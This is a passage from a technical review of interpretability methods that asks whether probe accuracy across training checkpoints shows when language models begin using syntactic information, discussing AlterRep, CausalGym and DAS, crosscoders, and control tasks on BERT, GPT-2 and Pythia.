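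Editing the state to "inside" raised the error probability by up to 14 points, with the strongest effect in layer 7. Editing it to "outside" lowered the probability by no more than 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 16 points. The error probability did not change significantly in sentences where both nouns had the same number or in those without a relative clause. Edits using ten random sets of eight directions produced only very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

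These effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8 of BERT's 12 layers, while a probe could tell words inside the clause from words outside it with more than 90% accuracy in every layer above the word embeddings. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, only edits in layers 12 to 17 worked as predicted. This is the most direct evidence that a probe can score high on a syntactic property in a layer where changing that property does not change the output as grammar predicts. However, Ravfogel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the negative results, because later layers are nonlinear and may transform an edited state in ways this method can't track. In the last layers, edits may also fail because the state at the verb already encodes whether the verb should be singular or plural, so the position of the clause no longer matters.

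BERT's input includes the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a next-word model must process incomplete sentences. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) studies this case in GPT-2, OpenAI's next-word model from 2019. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be the object of "left" or begin a new clause, as in "the party went on". A parser that reads from left to right keeps the pieces it has analysed so far on a stack. At each step it links the top two pieces in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word.

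Eisape and his co-authors trained three kinds of probe to predict these steps from GPT-2's states:

- a geometric probe, which works out the steps from distances between words after a linear transformation;
- a small neural network that reads the states of the top two words on the stack;
- a probe that has no stack and reads all the previous states.

They then used each probe to edit GPT-2. Starting from the state h, they took many small steps

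h ← h + ε ∇ₕ P(a | h),

where a is one of the two analyses of the sentence and P is the probability that the probe gives it. Each step moves the state in the direction that raises this probability fastest. For the edits they trained separate probes that had 40% of each state blanked out at random during training, and this made the edits more effective. Tucker and colleagues had proposed the technique to make a probe rely on every copy of a piece of information.

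Only the edits guided by the small neural network worked as predicted. In several layers of both the small and the largest GPT-2, moving the state towards the "new clause" analysis made continuations like "went on" more likely, and moving it towards the "object" analysis made continuations that fitted that analysis more likely. The paper reports the largest effect, in layer 2 of the small model, as both about eightfold and 3 nats. These figures are inconsistent, since eightfold is 3 bits and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20. Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms. The edits' effects on continuations that fitted both analyses or neither were harder to interpret.

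The probe without a stack assigned higher probabilities to the parser's correct steps than the small neural network did, but edits guided by it did not have the expected effect. If the researchers had chosen the probe with the best score, they would have concluded that the parse doesn't affect GPT-2's predictions. The successful probe is nonlinear, so the experiment is evidence that GPT-2 uses parse information, but it doesn't show that the information is linearly decodable. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the same probe design to Pythia-70m, whose checkpoints are public, so researchers could in principle repeat the edits throughout its training.

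### Bracket sequences

In natural language it is hard to know which variables a model should keep track of. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". Their basic setting has 20 types of bracket, and at most 10 brackets can be open at once. To close a bracket correctly, a model must identify the most recent one that is still open, which is the top of the stack. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and they chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time, even when its partner was ten or more positions back.

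The researchers looked for depth, distance and the top of the stack. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. They read the top of the stack directly from the attention weights, since at a closing bracket the second layer's head put at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket.

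All three quantities looked decodable, but interventions on them had very different effects. Erasing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Erasing the two main distance directions did not lower it either, whereas removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points on average. Blocking the single attention link to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

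This comparison doesn't cleanly show that only the top of the stack is used, because the interventions differed. The researchers erased depth and distance from the residual stream, but tested the top of the stack by cutting an attention link. Erasing the top of the stack from the residual stream, where a linear classifier could recover it perfectly, did much less damage than cutting the link. Erasure alone might therefore have made the top of the stack look unimportant too.

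The probes read the output of the last layer, after the attention head has fetched the matching bracket, so erasing depth there can't show whether the head relied on it earlier. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the vectors that the head compares to compute its attention. Removing eight dimensions cut its attention to the top of the stack by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry that the probes decode.

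Distance was also only weakly decodable. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.35 with the true distances on ordinary test strings, and in absolute terms they were worse than always guessing the average. The depth probe did better, at 0.67. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that depth remains decodable from the final states although the output no longer depends on it there.

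The paper also includes a small experiment on subject-verb agreement. The researchers trained the same kind of transformer on template sentences with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns were randomly singular or plural, and a marker where the verb belonged. Accuracy was above 99% across four training runs, however many phrases there were. A probe could decode the subject's number almost perfectly, and blocking the attention link from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four runs. In the fourth, part of the information travelled through the first layer, so the researchers had to block the link in both layers.

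Sharma and colleagues present this as the same dissociation in natural language, but the subject's grammatical number was decodable and the model clearly depended on it. The number of intervening phrases might be decodable but unused, but they report no experiment that erased it. Their results do show that two runs can solve the same agreement task through different layers, so an intervention at one fixed layer could fail to detect that some runs use a property.

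### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

If probe scores showed how well a model handles syntax, models with higher scores should make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 public models with up to 8 billion parameters, including several from the Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo families. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on about 40,000 parsed sentences. Two learn a transformation under which the distance between two words' vectors approximates their distance in the dependency tree, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. A probe's score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. The researchers measured grammatical choices with BLiMP, which has 67 test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each.

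Across the 32 models, probe scores predicted almost nothing about performance on BLiMP or subject-verb agreement. For the best-known of the three probes, a model that scored 10 points higher did about 1.3 points better on BLiMP, but this relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) and explained about 5% of the variation. For the probe that predicts heads, the slope was zero. On subject-verb agreement, all three slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

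The two distance-based probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, which concerns words like "himself" and "themselves". But a control probe that learns similarities between word meanings and ignores context significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. The researchers take this as a warning that one significant correlation among many tests may mean little.

They also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. For four difficult test sets, two of them on agreement, they checked whether the probe had recovered the one link that should decide the choice, such as the link between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed between 40% and 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin flips would. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models with significantly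 higher probe scores on the sentences they got right.

Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, so their evidence about scores doesn't show whether the models use the syntactic information that probes decode. All 32 models might rely on dependency structure but differ in how linearly they encode it, in which case we could learn little about their grammar from their probe scores. On some tests, the models' BLiMP results also vary too little for a probe to have much to predict. The study compares finished models, whereas both scores rise anyway during a single model's training.

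### From finished models to checkpoints

If a finished model can hold a property in decodable form without using it, so can a checkpoint, and a rise in a probe's score at step 1,000 does not prove that the model began to use the property then. One convincing case of decodability without use is enough to make this point. Good candidates are phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer and relative clauses in the layers where AlterRep did not have the predicted effect. Anyone who reports the onset of decodability as the onset of use therefore needs other evidence.

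The inference doesn't establish that decodability and use begin at different times for any particular property, or how far apart they are. The evidence from finished models compares different properties, layers or models at the end of training, whereas a probe curve tracks one property at one place in one model over time. It could be that BERT's last layer never uses phrase boundaries, and also that the subject's number at the position before the verb becomes decodable and used at the same step in every training run. A probe curve can date the start of use as long as the property it tracks becomes decodable and used at the same time. Tests on a finished model can't show whether this happened, because both began earlier in training. The argument from training pressure gives some reason to expect them to begin close together.

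In the largest of the basic bracket transformers, the depth probe's correlation, the attention to the top of the stack and the accuracy on the task had all levelled off by step 5,000 of 500,000. A researcher who used the depth probe to date the learning of bracket matching would have got roughly the right date, even though erasing the depth information at the end of training has almost no effect. So a plot of these measures over training may show no difference in timing between information the model uses and information it barely uses.

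Elazar et al. reason that a model can't use information that a probe fails to recover, so the onset of decodability would at least give the earliest possible date for use. This doesn't hold for a linear probe, which can miss information that the model already uses, as in the earlier example with the product of two numbers. A linear probe curve therefore gives neither the earliest nor the latest possible date for use. Finding out whether decodability or use began first requires intervening on the checkpoints.

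## The case for tracking the representation the model acts on

Researchers in the third group start from a choice the model makes, such as "is" or "are", rather than from a property linguists have labelled. A probe may find a copy of the property that no later layer uses, so they look for the part of the internal state that the choice depends on and track it across training checkpoints. This should show directly when the model starts using it.

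### Usage-based probing

Lasri and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for this approach. They call an encoding of a property functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it. To tell the two apart, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose a task that requires the property.
2. Check that the model does the task well. If it does, it must be using the property somewhere.
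3. Remove one candidate encoding from the states and see whether the model now fails.

The second step makes a null result easier to interpret than it is in amnesic probing of arbitrary labels. When Elazar and his co-authors erased phrase boundaries from BERT and little changed, one explanation was that word prediction doesn't need phrase boundaries. Agreement does need the subject's number. If erasing an encoding of number leaves the model's agreement intact, the researcher has probably erased the wrong encoding or left another copy in place.

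Lasri and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT, which had to fill in a hidden verb in Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. They fitted linear probes for grammatical number to four sets of states (nouns, visible verbs, hidden verbs, and nouns and verbs mixed together) and used each probe as the starting point for iterative nullspace projection.

They measured decodability as a reduction in uncertainty,

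I(R → N) = H(N) − H(N | R),

where H(N) is the uncertainty about a word's number before anyone looks at its state R, and H(N | R) is the uncertainty that remains after the best linear probe has read the state. If singular and plural are equally common, H(N) is 1 bit, and a probe that leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty extracts 0.95. For nouns and visible verbs the extracted information was close to the maximum in every layer. It also reached the maximum for the mixed set, so a linear probe can read number from nouns and verbs together.

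The interventions show that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb but uses separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. It therefore doesn't have the single general representation of number that the earlier result alone might suggest. Lasri and colleagues also found that information about number passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

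This affects where to run a probe. Number stays almost fully decodable at the noun in all 12 layers, but if the transfer is over by layer 8, the verb no longer draws on the noun's state in layer 10, and a probe curve from that layer would track information the model has already used. The procedure is also limited for studying training, because its second step requires a model that does the task well, which rules out checkpoints where the model is only beginning to learn agreement.

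### Swapping one direction between two sentences

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark of 29 tasks for finding the representations a model uses. Four tasks test agreement, and seven test licensing, where an earlier word determines whether a later one such as "any" or "himself" is allowed. Six use garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misparse at first, and four test whether the model keeps track of an open subordinate clause. The other eight involve long-distance dependencies, such as the link between "who" at the start of a clause and the gap it leaves later.

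All but one of the tasks come from SyntaxGym, a collection of psycholinguistic tests with fewer than 50 items each. The researchers converted the items into templates, which gave them enough sentences to train on, and dropped the ungrammatical sentences.

A typical pair now consists of two sentence beginnings that need different verb forms. "The author near the senators" takes "is", and "The authors near the senators" takes "are". Both contain the same distracting noun, "senators".

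One sentence of the pair serves as the base, b, and the other as the source, s. The aim is to change the model's state while it processes the base, so that it continues as if it had received the source. If f(b) and f(s) are the residual-stream vectors at the same position and layer in the two sentences, and a is a direction of length 1, the edit replaces f(b) with

f(b) + (f(s) · a − f(b) · a) a.

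The term in brackets is the difference between the two sentences along a. Adding it gives the base state the source's value along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. For example, if the plural source sentence has the value 2 along a and the singular base sentence has −2, the edit adds 4a to the singular sentence's state. In AlterRep, which Ravfogel and colleagues used on relative clauses, the experimenter picks a strength α, whereas here the new value comes from a real sentence.

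The score for an edit is a log odds-ratio,

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b, s) / p*(y_b | b, s) ],

where y_b and y_s are the correct continuations of the base and the source, p is the original model and p* the edited one. If the model prefers "is" by 3 logits and the edit produces an equally strong preference for "are", the score is 6. An edit that only wipes out the preference scores 3, and one without any effect scores 0.

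In the worked example's invented model, swapping the state h scores 0 at the second checkpoint, where grammatical number is decodable but w is zero, and 6 at the third. The score therefore measures use directly, but it also depends on how strong the model's preference was before the swap. At a checkpoint where the model prefers the right verb by only 0.2 logits, even a perfect swap scores 0.4.

### Directions from a probe and from DAS

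The edit needs a direction, and CausalGym compares seven ways of choosing one. A linear probe supplies its weight vector, which researchers fit without looking at the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a random direction, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts a to minimise

−Σ log p*(y_s | b, s)

over the training pairs. In other words, it looks for the direction along which a swap makes the source's continuation most probable. Arora and colleagues trained each DAS direction for 100 steps on 400 examples, which were 200 sentence pairs used in both directions.

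An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. Suppose the state before the verb has two entries. The first averages 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, with noise of variance 1. The second averages 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, with noise of variance 4. The later layers ignore the first entry and set the preference for "are" over "is" to three times the second.

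The best linear classifier puts most of its weight on the first entry, which is less noisy, so its direction is about (0.99, 0.12). For an average pair with a plural base, a swap along that direction moves the second entry only from 1 to 0.48, so the model still prefers "are" and the score is 1.6. Swapping the second entry alone would reverse the preference and give a score of 6.

DAS would settle on a third direction, about (0.53, 0.85), because it best meets the training objective for the average pair. This direction uses the large difference in the first entry to push the second down to −2.24, well past the −1 that a singular subject normally produces. It scores 9.7, while copying the source's whole state would score only 6. DAS has found the entry that the model reads, but its score exaggerates how much the model's ordinary processing depends on that entry.

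### The scores for Pythia-1B

Arora and colleagues ran the comparison on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every task, layer and position in the template, they found a direction with each method and scored it on 100 new examples. They took the score at the best position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers. Averaging over layers is justified because information from the input has to pass through the residual stream at every layer, at some position, to reach the output.

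In Pythia-1B, DAS averaged 10.74 over the 29 tasks and the linear probe 3.66. Those figures correspond to multiplying the odds of the source's continuation by about 46,000 and about 39. The difference between the two groups' average states, which needs no training, gave 3.17, and a random direction gave 0.03. Probes for the same property in the same states can evidently also pick out directions with very different effects, depending on how they are fitted. In Pythia-70M, the best probe with a standard penalty on large weights scored 2.70, a probe without a penalty scored 1.72, and probes with a penalty that drives most weights to zero scored no more than 0.75.

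The researchers built a control task to measure how much of DAS's lead came from its freedom to steer the model. They kept the same sentences but replaced the two correct continuations with arbitrary words. For example, instead of producing "he" after a sentence about John and "she" after one about Jane, the edit now had to produce "dog" or "give". A model trained on ordinary text has no mechanism connecting gender with those two words, so a high score on this task must come from the method.

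Subtracting the control score from the real score reverses the order, with a control-adjusted effect of 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. At the positions where DAS did best on the real tasks, its control scores must have averaged at least 7.4. The reversal appears only in models with at least 160 million parameters. DAS stays ahead in the two smallest models, and the methods tie at 70 million parameters.

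The probe's lead may be smaller than it looks. Its adjusted figure is higher than its raw one, which can happen only if its control scores were negative at the positions that count toward the figure. The edits there moved "dog" and "give" slightly the wrong way, and subtracting the negative scores raised the probe's figure. If negative control scores counted as zero, the figure could not exceed 3.66.

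The results also differ greatly between constructions, which the average does not show. The table gives results for Pythia-1B and, for comparison, the effect of copying the source's whole state.

| Task | DAS | Probe | Whole state | DAS, control-adjusted | Probe, control-adjusted | Whole state, control-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 5.81 | 4.78 | 4.91 | 4.74 | 6.26 | 6.27 |
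| "Any" after a negated subject | 10.51 | 4.33 | 4.41 | 3.32 | 4.63 | 4.83 |
| Filler-gap dependency into a prepositional phrase | 11.82 | 6.23 | 6.22 | 3.51 | 5.94 | 5.74 |
| Garden path that a comma would prevent | 22.09 | 2.08 | 3.20 | 6.47 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| All 29 tasks | 10.74 | 3.66 | 4.23 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 |

Before the adjustment, DAS has a larger effect than the whole-state swap in every row, as in the invented example. A direction that only carried over the source's information could not do this, so part of the effect must come from pushing the model into states that neither sentence produces.

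For agreement, the probe's direction has nearly as much effect as the whole state (4.78 against 4.91), which is fair evidence in favor of probe curves. In the finished Pythia-1B, a linear probe reads grammatical number along much the same direction that the verb depends on, at least at the best position in each layer. In the garden-path row, however, the probe's direction has little effect and DAS stays well ahead even after the adjustment, so a researcher who relied on the probe could miss most of what the model uses.

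Later studies have used both the method and the control. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the same swap and score to filler-gap sentences in seven languages, and trains only on sentences the model already handles correctly. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) studies syntactic islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot normally be linked into. It reports the score minus a control condition to distinguish the model's own mechanism from the mere separability of the labels.

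### Two constructions through training

Arora and colleagues then repeated the experiment on earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using two of the harder tasks. One involves negative polarity items, words like "any" that need a negation earlier in the sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", the sentence needs "some" instead. The other involves filler-gap dependencies. After "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", a word like "him" must follow. If "who" replaces "that", the sentence has to end there, because "who" is already the object of "of".

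In the finished model, information about the negation moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to the auxiliary "has" in the middle layers, and to the main verb "landed" in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict "any". The table shows when each step first appeared during training.

| Construction | Training step | Positions where the swap changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Any" after a negation | 1,000 | "No" or "The", in every layer but the last, and the main verb |
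| | 2,000 | The auxiliary joins in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" or "The" retreats to the early layers |
| | 3,000 | "That" joins as another stop |
| Filler-gap | 2,000 | "That" or "who", the first "the" after it, and the final word |
| | After 10,000 | The main verb joins |

For both constructions, the model at first sends the information straight from the word that differs to the place where it predicts, and later adds intermediate stops. The researchers conclude that it learns the mechanisms "in discrete stages, not gradually".

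The evidence for the stages is stronger than the evidence that the changes between them were abrupt. Steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 are neighbouring checkpoints, so a smooth change over several hundred steps would look as abrupt as a sudden one. The scores are also raw, without the control, and DAS found some effect even at step 0, when the weights were random, so it is unclear how far to trust any single score from an early checkpoint. The order of the stages is better supported because it depends on where in the sentence the effect was strongest, and the probe directions and DAS gave largely the same positions.

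If the stages are right, where a researcher places a probe can affect when the model appears to learn a construction. Suppose a researcher probes for negation at "has" in a middle layer and finds that the negation becomes decodable there at step 2,000. By then the model may have been using the negation for a thousand steps through a direct route that bypassed "has". In that case, the researcher would mistake a change in route for the learning of the construction.

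Several constructions can also share one representation, and a separate probe for each construction would not reveal this. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models learn filler-gap dependencies, describes earlier work that applied DAS to Pythia-6.9B and found evidence that seven types of filler-gap construction share one representation.

### One feature dictionary for several checkpoints

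CausalGym requires researchers to specify the contrast in advance and fit a new direction at every checkpoint, so the directions at steps 1,000 and 2,000 may not represent the same thing. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) address this by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once.

They build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns. Separate autoencoders for separate checkpoints would produce dictionaries with no correspondence between them. A crosscoder reads the states of all the checkpoints together and produces one list of feature activations:

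f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + e)  and  x̂_c = D_c f + d_c.

Here x_c is the state that checkpoint c computes for a given word, f is the shared list, and x̂_c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of x_c. The matrices E_c and D_c belong to checkpoint c, e and d_c are offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero. If only one checkpoint represents a feature, that feature's columns in the other checkpoints' D matrices shrink.

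Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, using the states after the middle layer. To choose checkpoints for Pythia-1B, they looked for jumps in accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tests and for changes in the similarity of the states. They picked the checkpoints at 128 million tokens (step 64), 1 billion (step 512), 4 billion (step 2,000) and 286 billion (step 143,000). Accuracy was about 50% at 128 million tokens and above 90% at 4 billion.

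They interpret a smaller rise at 1 billion tokens as a sign that the model learns some kinds of agreement, such as agreement with irregular plurals, before others. But some of the early gain could reflect a general preference for certain verb forms. The Pythia models that Yao and colleagues tested still favoured the singular verb at step 512, whatever the subject.

### The Relative Indirect Effect

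To measure whether a feature matters for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues set it to zero and record what happens to the verb. Their measure of error is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb),

and the indirect effect of a feature is m after the feature's removal minus m before it. If the model favours the right verb by 3 and removing a plural-noun feature cuts that to 2, m rises from −3 to −2 and the indirect effect is 1. A positive effect means that the feature was helping.

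Removing 16,384 features one at a time would take very many runs, so the researchers estimate all the effects together with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope of m at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero, then multiplies the average by the size of the change. They set estimates below 0.1 to zero.

The Relative Indirect Effect compares a feature's importance at two checkpoints:

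|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|).

A feature with an effect of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one gets 0.75, which is the later effect divided by the sum of the two. A value near 0 means the feature matters almost only at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters almost only at the later one. With three checkpoints, each effect is divided by the sum of all three, giving three shares that add up to 1.

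By design, the measure ignores the overall size and sign of a feature's effects. A feature with an effect of 0.1 at both checkpoints scores 0.5, the same as one with an effect of 2 at both. A feature that helps at the earlier checkpoint and does equal harm at the later one also scores 0.5, even though its role has changed.

Here are four features from the crosscoder that covers Pythia-1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Each is listed with the researchers' description and the share of its effect that occurs at each checkpoint.

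| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At 1 billion tokens, the features that matter for predicting the verb respond to particular words and word endings. An ending like "-ists" is a good clue to a plural subject, but only a small part of the vocabulary has it. By 4 billion tokens, the model's prediction of the verb depends on a feature for a whole class of plural nouns. The preposition feature gains nearly all of its importance after that. Prepositions could help with agreement because they often introduce a phrase containing an attractor, as in "the keys to the cabinet", though the researchers did not test that explanation.

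A separate crosscoder comparing the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens shows the same drift at an earlier stage. A feature for the irregular plural "people" scores 0.53, so it matters about equally at both checkpoints. A feature for nouns ending in "-ists" scores 0.91, so nearly all of its importance comes at the later checkpoint.

Accuracy on agreement barely changes between 4 and 286 billion tokens, yet new features keep gaining influence over the verb throughout. Similarly, the multilingual model BLOOM-1B does about equally well on number agreement at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but its ten most important features overlap much more between languages at the later checkpoint, especially between those written in the Latin script. A model's representation can therefore change while its accuracy stays level, and neither a behavioural curve nor a probe curve at its ceiling would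 show the change.

### The ablation checks

Integrated gradients only estimate what ablation would do, so Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates. They took the ten most important features for each of four agreement tests, removed them one by one, and calculated the ratio of the damage at the later checkpoint to the damage at the earlier one. This ratio's average rank correlation with the Relative Indirect Effect was 0.945 for Pythia-1B and 0.952 for OLMo-1B.

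The Relative Indirect Effect always rises with the ratio of the two estimated effects, so the check shows that the estimates rank features in almost the same order as real ablation does. It doesn't show that the features are the right units. The researchers removed features one at a time, so two features that duplicated each other could both look unimportant. They caution that gradient methods do not guarantee causal relationships, that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose.

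Replacing the real state with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised Pythia-1B's prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion, and 0.54 at 286 billion, the last checkpoint. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what the model uses at that checkpoint, and the preposition feature's share of 0.99 describes only the part that the crosscoder captures.

### Dates for causal effect only

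Both studies date when a representation begins to affect the output, but not when the same property became decodable, so they can't show whether there was a gap between the two or how long it lasted. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues fitted linear probes to the checkpoints of Pythia-1B and swapped states along the probes' directions, but for those checkpoints they report the effect of the swaps and not the probes' accuracy. The accuracies would show whether negation was already decodable at "has" before step 2,000, when swapping it there began to affect the output.

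Results from Bayazit and colleagues hint that how strongly a model's states contain a feature is a less reliable guide to how much the model uses it early in training. They compared the Relative Indirect Effect with an older measure, based on the size of a feature's columns in D, which shows how strongly each checkpoint's states contain the feature, whether or not the verb depends on it. The older measure had an average rank correlation of 0.787 with the damage from ablation across the Pythia-1B comparisons, but only 0.710 between 128 million and 1 billion tokens. In that early period, the correlation was 0.316 for agreement across a distracting noun and 0.941 for irregular plurals.

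When Pythia-1B's agreement was starting to form, how strongly a feature was present was sometimes a poor guide to how much the verb depended on it. The figures come from a handful of features per test, and the size of a column in D is not the same as a probe's accuracy. The figures also don't show whether a feature appeared in the states before or after it began to affect the verb.

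## Whether a rising curve reflects the model or the probe

Before comparing a probe curve with any measure of use, a researcher needs to know what made the curve rise. A probe's score depends on the model's states and on what the classifier learns from its labelled examples. A part-of-speech probe could do well by recognising each word from its state and remembering the word's usual tag. In that case, a rising curve might show only that training the language model had made words easier to tell apart.

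### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, it works as follows:

1. Give each word type (each distinct word, such as "run") one tag at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might become a preposition everywhere.
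3. Train a probe of the same design on the same states to predict the random tags, and score it on other sentences.
4. Subtract this score from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. It can only guess on words absent from its training sentences.

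Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model made of two LSTM layers that read each sentence in both directions. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences. A bilinear probe extends a linear probe to pairs of words, scoring each pair with a single weight matrix. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

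| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edge | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edge | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edge | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

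The three tagging probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the two with hidden layers can also memorise a random tag for most words. On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the arbitrary rules than on English grammar. (The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its own table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which blanks out part of the input at random.)

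Smaller probes memorise less. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, which supports using linear probes for checkpoint curves, but even the linear probe learned the random tags of 71% of words.

Selectivity figures from different experiments are hard to compare. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used a probe with one hidden layer on RoBERTa and got 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task, a selectivity of 33 points. Hewitt and Liang's probe, which had a similar design, had a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two experiments differ in the model, the text and the number of tags (17 against 45). To compare selectivity across checkpoints, the probe's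 size, labelled data and training length all have to stay fixed.

### Selectivity along a curve

Suppose a tagging probe's accuracy rises from 90% at step 1,000 to 96% at step 10,000, while its accuracy on the control task falls from 85% to 70%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rises from 5 points to 26. Only 6 of the 21 added points come from better tagging, and the other 15 come from the probe getting worse at memorising words.

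The falling control score gives some support to the view that the model has learned syntax. At step 1,000, the probe could have got most of its score by memorising. At step 10,000 memorising is harder, yet the probe tags real text better, so it is probably relying more on something other than the word itself. However, selectivity would have risen from 5 to 20 even if accuracy on real tags had stayed at 90%. In that case, the states would have lost information about which word was there without becoming any more useful for tagging.

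This also affects the step at which a property first counts as decodable. If the probe had to beat the control by ten points, a margin fixed in advance, parts of speech would not count as decodable at step 1,000, even though the probe is right 90% of the time. They would count as decodable at step 10,000, mostly because the control score changed. Plotting the two accuracies separately, next to their difference, would show which one changed.

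The control score changes because training affects how easily a probe can recognise a word from its state, and published results show both increases and decreases. The table compares linear tagging probes on untrained and trained networks. The GPT-2 figures come from *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022).

| States | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, read by an untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
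| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2, trained | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

In ELMo, words are hardest to recognise from the second trained layer. Probes on that layer tag barely more accurately than probes on the untrained network, but Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second-layer probes depend much less on word identity and must be using something the model learned. In GPT-2, however, training made words easier to recognise.

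The starting points probably explain the difference. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network took as input word vectors that ELMo had already learned, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. Checkpoint 0 of a public suite resembles the random GPT-2, so a control curve over a whole training run might rise while the model learns to tell words apart and fall once the upper layers use more of their capacity for other information.

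### The objection from prompting

Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their GPT-2 results. They replaced the external probe with GPT-2 itself, which received a sentence followed by the word to be tagged and had to produce a symbol for the tag. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors that steer the model towards the task.

On the random GPT-2, prompting tagged 13.1% of words correctly, barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, so by this baseline it learns almost nothing by itself. But on the trained GPT-2 its accuracy on the control task was 74.48%, which left a selectivity of 19.8 points, less than half the linear probe's. The control task therefore ranked the probes in the opposite order from the untrained-model baseline.

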